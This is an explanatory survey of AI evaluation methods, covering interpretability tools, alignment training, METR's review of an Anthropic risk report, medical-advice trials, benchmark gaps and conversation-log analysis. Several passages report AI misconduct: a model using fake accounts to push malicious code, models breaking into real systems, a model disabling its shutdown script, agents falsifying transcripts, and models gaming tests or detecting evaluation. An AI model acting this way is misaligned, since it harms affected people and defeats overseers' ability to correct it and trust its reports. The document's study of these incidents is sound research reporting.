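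The features come without names, so a researcher reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guesses what they have in common. An autoencoder can have millions of features, too many to label by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes software that uses language models to write the labels and then scores them. A named feature can serve as a probe or a steering vector, like u in the example above. The autoencoder never rebuilds the activation perfectly, so the list of features omits part of it, and a label that fits the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones.

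*A Pragmatic Vision* reports that a Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed with the results. The team reduced the reconstruction error but couldn't say what a smaller error was useful for. It had predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had expected, such as features that represent whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, they did no better than simple steering vectors.

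Researchers also disagree about whether such a decomposition is necessary. The usual argument for it is that single neurons rarely have a meaning people can understand. But Henry reports that Goodfire now claims most neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. Goodfire acknowledges that its figures come from preliminary audits and that it hand-picked its one example from a model of that size.

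### Translating activations into text

A probe usually outputs a number, and some tools, such as the Jacobian lens, output single words. The lens estimates which concepts a model represents at a middle layer. It calculates how a small change in the activation would affect later computation, and averages this over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) found that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. They got more reliable readings by grouping similar activations and mostly discarding the poor groups.

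The natural language autoencoders that Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 produce whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate of the original activation. If the verbalizer turned the activation (5, 6) into "about to praise a weak plan" and the reconstructor turned that into (4.8, 6.1), the description would score well. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both copies to bring the estimates closer to the originals.

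The descriptions grew more informative during training on all three Claude models the team tried. They revealed, for example, a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. This could help a developer investigate unequal treatment, but finding a guess about someone's gender in the activations doesn't show that the model gave that person worse advice.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can score well while misdescribing what the activation does, because it needs only enough information for the reconstructor to pick out the right activation. For example, if the two copies came to use "a birthday party" whenever the activation represented flattery, the reconstructor could rebuild the activation accurately from a false description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that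 nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithful descriptions, and they checked their audit findings with other methods.

The problem also appears in practice. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training continues, descriptions of a model's activations become more useful for predicting its behaviour but also contain more unsupported details. Chen slowed this increase by training on the whole range of activations that a description could fit, instead of on a single one. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, recovered the source text from the activation and then had a separate model answer questions about that text. Their method recovered the gist up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the best existing method, and details up to 9.3 points more often. Descriptions of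 what a model has read are easier to check than descriptions of what it is about to do, but they are less useful for investigating its behaviour.

A true description of a model's activations may not explain its answer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description by whether it is true of the activation, and treats what the model computes next as a separate question. The medical probe that Basu and colleagues tested shows why the distinction matters, because it detected signs of danger in Qwen's activations that the model's written answers often left out.

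### What alignment training optimises

Interpretability researchers study a model after training or while it is under way, whereas alignment researchers try to change what training produces. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes the aim as a model that is helpful, harmless and honest. Developers have to turn such words into something a computer can maximise. In the standard method based on human ratings, they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer. They then adjust the main model's weights to maximise

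average reward − β × drift

The reward is the second model's score for the main model's answers. Drift measures how far the main model's word choices have moved from where they started, and β sets the penalty for moving. For agents that write code or use other software, the reward often comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The formula doesn't depend on what happens to the user afterwards unless developers build that in.

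Developers mostly judge whether alignment training has worked by the model's behaviour in further tests, such as how often it lies, gives dangerous help, or takes a forbidden shortcut. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game these tests. The Sonnet 4.5 audit shows why research on internals can be a useful check, since the test score alone would have suggested that the model had become perfectly behaved.

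### Two teams change direction

For years, many interpretability researchers hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, explaining every behaviour in terms of the model's parts. On 1 December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had given up this goal to work on problems with measurable results. The successes they had seen came from partial understanding, and a near-complete account still seemed far out of reach. They also thought that very capable AI might arrive fairly soon, which left less time for research that would take long to produce results.

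Working with sparse autoencoders persuaded the team that researchers easily fool themselves without an objective task. They now choose a safety goal, find a task on today's models that should track progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first. The task can mislead them in the same way that a proxy outcome can mislead research on users. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. It would pass a test made of such admissions but miss a strategic lie.

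Some readers of the announcement objected that important discoveries usually come from curiosity and cannot be planned. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that if interpretability must always beat simpler tools at some task, the work that survives will be whatever passes that test, which may not be the work that produces understanding. The DeepMind team concedes that part of the field should keep doing open-ended science, though its members disagree about how much. Their case for a partial shift is fairly strong, because even curious researchers need some way to find out when they are wrong. The case for everyone to shift would be weaker, since nobody set out to make the autoencoders' most useful findings.

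Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey explained the change on 3 December 2026. One reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. Another is that developers may soon learn less from reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also increasingly needs to investigate incidents in which its models did something they should not have.

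Anthropic now uses text-translation tools as the basis for monitors on live products, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An outside review in October 2026 tested how much assurance people can draw from evidence about models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger that its models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that nobody intended. The report argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from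 less pervasive misalignment. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Anthropic rated the risk as "low". A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called a closely related risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left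 out of the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, so their criticism is fairly credible. Their agreement that the risk is low is less reassuring than it sounds, because an argument based on limited abilities gets weaker as models become more capable.

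In November, METR published a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

### Why a model acted as it did

Studies of users can establish that a product harmed people, and tests can often reproduce what the model did. Learning why the model did it is harder and sometimes requires examining the model's internals.

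Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The test deliberately gave the model internet access and ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's publicly released models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model in one case used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested. Test scores could be the same under either explanation, while behaviour after release could be very different.

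How to fix a problem can also depend on its cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Better information might have prevented a break-in if the model's activations represented its targets as simulated. It would be a more serious problem for the developer if the activations represented the targets as real and the model continued anyway.

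Researchers can sometimes answer such a question without examining the model's internals. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it, one to finish a set of maths problems and the other to allow the shutdown. When the team made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

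This approach relies on the model's written reasoning being a fair guide to its behaviour. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had to investigate mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry points out that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, and that the investigators could not query the main model. The model's activations might have provided unedited evidence, though nobody has shown that current tools could explain such a long and complicated episode.

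When ChatGPT Health told an asthma patient to see a doctor within two days, the model might have failed to represent the danger, or it might have represented it but given it too little weight. If it failed to represent the danger, its developers would need to train it to recognise the emergency. If it gave the danger too little weight, more medical knowledge might not help, and they would have to change how the model turns what it has recognised into advice.

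## Why test scores do not carry over to people

Researchers can give the same medical cases to a model on its own and to people who consult it. They can then compare the results to measure what changes when people have to describe the symptoms, understand the reply and act on it.

### A trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. The researchers collected the data between 21 August and 14 October 2024 and tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. Newer models have since replaced all three.

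Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill at home. They revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what to mention.

The team randomly assigned each participant to use one of the three models or to join a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. An answer counted as correct on conditions if it named at least one from the doctors' list. Each group produced 600 responses.

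| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did about as well as the control group at choosing a course of action, but worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if about a third of the chatbot users succeeded, a little under half of the control group did.

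The fall from 95% to 34% probably makes the gap look larger than it is. The scoring favours long lists, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that named several had more chances of a match. For the course of action, which matters more to a patient and allows just one answer, the gap was about 12 points. Even alone, the models got it wrong 44% of the time, so the trial does not show people failing to use excellent medical advice. GPT-4o beat Llama 3 by 16 points when each worked alone, but that difference disappeared when people used them, and neither model's users did measurably better than the control group.

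In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, well below their scores when tested alone. The team read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out something the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later.

The models were also inconsistent. Two people described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain and got opposite advice. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes one message, which described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down, and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark, quiet room. The other person was correctly told to seek emergency care.

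Even when a model suggested the right condition, people often didn't choose it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions.

The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine that they were ill. Real patients can feel their symptoms and have more reason to ask follow-up questions, but they may also be frightened or in pain, so it is hard to say whether they would do better or worse.

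Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with current models. Google's symptom-checking trial in the Fitbit app, which used Gemini, suggests that a chatbot can recover some of the missing information by asking for it. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which Google offered to 5,960 American adults, compared a basic chatbot with two versions of an agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask, which is encouraging but is a proxy outcome. Neither study had a group without a chatbot, so neither shows whether a newer model would beat a search engine. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but leave open whether people using them would benefit.

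### Splitting the gap into parts

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used data from the trial to estimate where the accuracy went. Every benchmark takes some things for granted about how people will use a model, for example that they will describe their symptoms as clearly as a doctor would. The paper writes the evaluation–deployment gap as a sum, with one term for each assumption that fails in practice:

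R<sub>D</sub> − R<sub>B</sub> = Γ<sub>1</sub> + Γ<sub>2</sub> + Γ<sub>3</sub> + …

If R is an error rate, then R<sub>B</sub> is the rate on the benchmark, R<sub>D</sub> is the rate in deployment, and each Γ is the number of percentage points that one failed assumption adds. The error rate for naming a condition rose from about 5% on the benchmark to 66% in deployment, so the Γ terms must add up to about 61 percentage points.

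| Change to the test | Accuracy | Points lost | Kind of assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' complete description, one message | 95% | – | – |
| Patients' own wording, one message | 83% | 12 | Task |
| Patients' own wording, several turns | 64% | 19 | Task |
| The person gives the final answer | 34% | 30 | Outcome |

A task assumption is about whether the conversations in a benchmark resemble real ones. Researchers can check it by collecting real conversations and comparing them statistically with the benchmark's. If the two differ, they can write a better benchmark. An outcome assumption is about what happens beyond the conversation, such as whether people follow the advice or whether a convenient measure tracks their health. Researchers can't check this from conversations alone, so they have to observe people.

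The split between the 12 points and the 19 depends on which change is made first. Suppose the researchers had first spread the doctors' wording over several turns, then switched to the patients' wording. The first change might have lowered accuracy only to 90% (an invented figure), because later turns do little harm when the description is complete. The switch to the patients' wording would then have lowered accuracy by 26 points instead of 12. In either order, the two changes together lower accuracy from 95% to 64%, a total of 31 points.

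The last 30 points are what remains after the other two steps. Raman and colleagues attribute them to outcome assumptions and conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half of the gap. But some of the 30 points may be due to the model. About two thirds of the conditions the chatbots suggested were wrong, and someone who reads one right and one wrong suggestion can reasonably choose the wrong one. A model that made clear which condition was most likely might reduce this loss, and researchers could partly check for that by reading the conversations. Raman and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration from a single trial and warn that its numbers may not hold elsewhere.

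### Tests that begin too late

It makes sense that patients' own wording lowers accuracy, since turning a patient's account into an orderly case is a large part of a doctor's job. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between the account and the case the "preformulation gap". It cites a 1975 study in which doctors recorded a diagnosis for 80 new outpatients after reading the referral letter and taking a history. For 66 of the 80, this diagnosis matched the one the doctors finally accepted. A benchmark that supplies the finished history therefore leaves out much of the diagnostic work.

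An artificial format can also make a model look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated the structured test of ChatGPT Health on newer general-purpose models, with no real users. When the researchers replaced exam-style questions with messages like a patient's and let the models answer freely, accuracy rose for four of the five main models, by as much as 14.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a further check, Gemini 3.1 Pro got none of 25 answers right in one format and all 25 right in the other. These results make it somewhat less certain how often ChatGPT Health would under-triage emergencies in ordinary use, though this part of the study did not test that product.

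The same problem affects coding agents, which use a model to change software. Raman and colleagues describe coding as a field where tests represent real use fairly well, but *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) found that real requests differ greatly from test tasks. It compared 718 requests that developers had sent to coding agents with the tasks in two popular benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Developers gave little beyond a statement of the problem in 88% of the real requests, whereas only 7% of the benchmark tasks were that sparse.

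The team then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks in the style of real requests, keeping the underlying problem and the correct solution the same. All seven models solved fewer of the rewritten tasks than the originals, with an average drop of 6.4 percentage points, or 13.6% of a model's original score. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, for example, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 42.1% to 36.7%.

The ranking also changed, though the evidence for this is weaker than the paper suggests. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. But it finished only half a point ahead of Qwen, which is less than the variation between runs. The paper also reports a shift of 3.7 points between MiMo and Qwen, while its table of average scores implies 1.5. The best and worst models kept their places. A buyer could probably use the benchmark to tell strong models from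 weak ones, but not to choose between models with similar scores.

The most useful missing information was often a single sentence, which a developer could add or an agent could ask for. For bug fixes, leaving out what the program should have done lowered scores by an average of 8 points, whereas a casual tone made no consistent difference. The agents in this test could not ask questions, so the test may overstate what a developer would lose in practice. It also left out the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

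### What people do with the answer

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied what health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria did with a model's advice. According to an earlier presentation of the project (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025), the workers had about three years of training, and the aim was to see whether a model without special preparation could give them the kind of feedback a supervising doctor would.

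For each patient, the health worker wrote a care plan, received the model's comments and could then revise the plan. A doctor at the clinic treated the same patient and judged the plans from before and after the advice without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infections provided a further check.

The tool did well on the easier measures. Health workers were very satisfied with the advice and changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients, and academic doctors who later read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. After the advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more tests for anaemia and urinary tract infections that did. They didn't detect significantly more cases of any of the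 three conditions.

The academic doctors had only the notes to go on, so they may have preferred the revised plans because the plans read better. Abaluck and colleagues also report that health workers were only slightly more likely to follow advice that agreed with the clinic doctor's decision than advice that did not. This helps to explain why so many changes did so little good, since advice helps people only if they can tell when to take it.

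Fully trained doctors also have trouble judging when to follow a model's advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) analysed 736 answers that physicians gave first unaided and then with a model's help. Physicians who were wrong at first adopted the model's correct answer 64.3% of the time, and those who were right at first resisted its wrong answer 64.6% of the time.

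Physicians were more likely to accept the model's answer, right or wrong, when they judged that a cited source supported it. In those cases they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. The physicians rated the sources themselves, so part of this link may exist because those who already believed an answer saw more support for it. Still, it would be risky to assume that adding references makes medical advice safer.

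Users' ratings of an AI are a poor substitute for checking what users do. In a small experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated medical answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians rated the three clearly differently, while the laypeople rated all of them favourably. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete.

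### Simulated users

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so many developers have a second model play the user. This addresses one weakness of fixed questions, since the tested model has to hold a conversation. The method works only if the simulated user behaves like a person.

Bean and colleagues also ran their scenarios with GPT-4o playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, both well above the results with people. The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did. Their success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how well real participants did in it.

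In a larger comparison, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026) recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and shopping customer-service tasks, and had 31 models play the same customers. The people and the models dealt with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

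The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They gave all the details at once, stayed polite and rarely complained about its mistakes. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0%. An agent could do well with such customers and still handle a vague or irritated one badly.

More capable models did not reliably simulate people better. Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into a score from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0. Four models trained specifically to imitate people did no better. In a small experiment, the team told a simulator about the differences they had found, and its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, because making some behaviours more human made others less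 so.

The human customers also disagreed with the benchmark's automatic scoring, which checks whether the company's database ends up in the expected state. They considered 70.6% of the chats marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of the chats marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. The customers were not always right, since someone can leave a chat believing a booking went through when it did not. But a company that relied on the automatic score alone would miss many unhappy customers.

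Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. That seems sensible for customer service, where most simulators made the agent look better than it was. The evidence so far makes it harder to justify in medicine, because results with simulated patients barely predicted which scenarios people would find difficult.

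### The product and the model behind it

Researchers usually test a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets software send it messages directly. Ordinary users reach the model through an app or website, where the company may add instructions and filters.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes for GPT-4o and GPT-5. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model, Kimi K2, played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience. For the website, research assistants copied the messages across by hand. Two research assistants then graded each reply for harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

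GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller and reversed, with more harmful behaviour on the website. Researchers therefore can't correct an API result by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The mismatch is more serious because OpenAI's documentation presents these API versions as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT.

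Results also changed over time. In August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's launch, an earlier project called SpiralBench found about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour from the model through the API. When Kirgis and colleagues used the same prompts in October, the ratio was roughly reversed. OpenAI had probably changed the model without changing its name. The sizes of all these differences are uncertain, because there were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and route, the two graders agreed only moderately, and no real users took part.

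Test format also affects scores for other kinds of safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that safety scores can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, and that the size of the difference cannot be predicted from a single format. It recommends testing models in every setup developers intend to use, including agent setups.

### Benchmarks as a first filter

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that current methods do not reliably measure what models can do or how they tend to behave, and that research on better measures is still "immature and fragmented". It cites a medical study in which models that did well on benchmarks still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. It concludes that understanding a system's risk requires examining how different people use it and what happens to them, because no set of tests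 can anticipate every use.

The gap between how AI performs in tests and how it performs in use existed before chatbots. Mondal and Bhardwaj give the example of a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis. It did well in its developer's own checks, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients.

Benchmarks are still worth using because they are quick and cheap, and they put no patients at risk. If a model often gives dangerous advice when it has a complete and well-organised case, a hospital has little reason to try it on people who will leave things out. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 study of respiratory questions, found major safety errors in all three models it tested. It concluded, without involving any patients, that the models should not decide emergency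 triage on their own.

Failing a benchmark is usually more informative than passing one, provided the format is fair. A model that can give the right advice in its own words but not by choosing a multiple-choice answer might fail an exam-style test and still serve patients well.

Benchmarks are much less useful for choosing among the models that pass. Bean and colleagues compared their users' results with the models' scores on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users' success rate was below 20%. Raman and colleagues would therefore begin an evaluation with benchmarks, then test the remaining assumptions in stages, first with real conversations and then by studying what people do.

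## What conversation records show

AI companies already hold the real conversations that benchmarks lack. Their usage logs, the records of conversations and other activity on a product, contain what people typed, what the model replied and sometimes how people rated the reply. These people described their own problems in their own words, unlike study participants who are paid to imagine an illness.

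The logs are also very private and far too large for people to read. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of ChatGPT's consumer plans were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025. Companies therefore have a model read the conversations and give researchers only a summary.

### How a model summarises the logs

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built for this purpose and now calls Anthropic Insights. It works as follows:

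1. A researcher writes a fixed set of questions, such as what task the user is working on, or whether Claude pushes back on the user at any point.
2. Claude reads each conversation in a random sample and answers every question, under instructions to leave out private details.
3. Software counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. It converts each open-ended answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are close together.
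4. The system drops any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. Claude reads some of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again leaving out private details.
6. A model checks the descriptions, and the system deletes any group whose description still contains private information.

The researcher gets the descriptions and counts but never sees a conversation. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. When Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, it put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

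They also audited a run on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final groups. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) dispute that the system reliably protects users, based on tests with invented medical chats on their own copy of it. They also argue that a later outside audit for Anthropic did not settle the matter.

Anthropic follows different rules when it uses the tool to look for abuse. Authorised employees can then trace a suspicious group of conversations to particular accounts and read those that are flagged. In one case they found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

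### How the summaries go wrong

In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups use the system to study their own questions. In its guidance for them, in the *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company was unusually frank about the errors to expect.

If researchers ask Claude about a set of conversations as though each one contains a certain thing, Claude will report finding it in all of them. Asked what each user thinks of running, for example, Claude might conclude that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes it, reasoning that readers prefer to sit still. The error is worse when researchers ask what Claude did wrong, because Claude will name a fault even in conversations where it behaved well, and the results will suggest that something goes wrong in every conversation. Researchers can reduce this error by allowing the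 answer "nothing notable".

The descriptions also tend to make ordinary conversations sound alarming, because the system's instructions favour clearly naming harmful behaviour. This helps Anthropic find real harm, but a description may call legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" or a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". A group's label often fits its most worrying conversations better than its typical ones.

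Results also depend on how the question is worded. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one question from the University of Oxford's researchers because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. Two runs with the same question and conversations will also produce different groups. Claude may describe one behaviour in several ways, so the software may split it into several groups. Each conversation goes into only one group, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic. For these reasons, Anthropic advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended groups only to learn what it looks like.

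Researchers who use Anthropic Insights cannot reread the conversations, as a sceptical colleague could reread the transcripts of an interview study. A confident description of a misread conversation looks just like an accurate one. An early manual check found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. That check covered only questions about topics, not the questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions that matter more to anyone studying harm.

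Researchers can test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share. Anthropic's partners did so before their main runs, and OpenAI used WildChat to compare its classifiers with human judgement. But *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found that WildChat over-represents expert users and contains a lot of automated traffic, so a question that works well on WildChat may work less well on ordinary users' conversations.

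### What people use ChatGPT for

Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. (The figure of 1.5 million conversations in OpenAI's announcement may come from a second sample, of 1.58 million messages from about 130,000 users.) The sample covers several models, such as GPT-4o and o3, but ends before GPT-5's release. Software removed personal details, and GPT-5 mini classified each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context.

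By the end of the period, practical guidance made up about 29% of messages, and writing and seeking information each made up about 24%. Over the whole period, users asked for tutoring or teaching in 10.2% of messages, and 4.2% of messages were about programming. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9%, and games and role play for 0.4%.

The 1.9% figure corrects an earlier ranking by another researcher, who listed therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI, based on examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles. People probably post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce more often than about one that shortened an email, and a random sample of messages avoids this bias.

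At 2.6 billion messages a day, even 1.9% is about 50 million. This figure doesn't show how many people sent them, since a few heavy users or many occasional ones could produce the same total.

The figure also measures the topic of conversations, not how much people rely on ChatGPT emotionally. Someone who wants help with a letter to an estranged sister may count under writing, and someone frightened by a diagnosis may count under health. The sample excludes users who gave their age as under 18, were not logged in, or had opted out of sharing their messages for training, as well as conversations that users had deleted. The excluded users might use ChatGPT differently, and people may delete very personal conversations that they regret.

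The team estimated satisfaction by having a model look for signs of it in the user's next message. Self-expression, the category that includes relationships, did best, with more than seven good exchanges for every bad one. The ratio for requests involving images and other media was only 1.7. This measure is a proxy for satisfaction, and a study of Claude gives reason to distrust it in personal conversations like those in the self-expression category.

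### Conversations that could disempower users

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harm that cannot be seen from a list of topics. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values.

Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might give them false ideas about how well they would suit other roles. It might lead them to put pay ahead of the creative fulfilment they care about more. Or it might draft a cover letter that leaves out their real motives, and they then send the letter unchanged.

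Because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, the team mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to disempowerment. They took 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales.

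| Potential for | What a severe case looks like | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The model confirms a delusion or provides invented information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 76,000 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the model | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 |

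The last column gives rough daily totals for a large chatbot, based on Sharma and colleagues' illustrative volume of 100 million conversations a day. Each conversation is counted separately, so a person who had five such conversations in a day would count five times.

The totals also rely on the assumption that the product's users and model resemble Claude's. On Claude.ai, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one scale, compared with under 1% of those about software. Software came up in about 40% of all conversations. Two products with the same model could therefore have quite different overall rates if people used one mainly for programming and the other mainly for personal advice.

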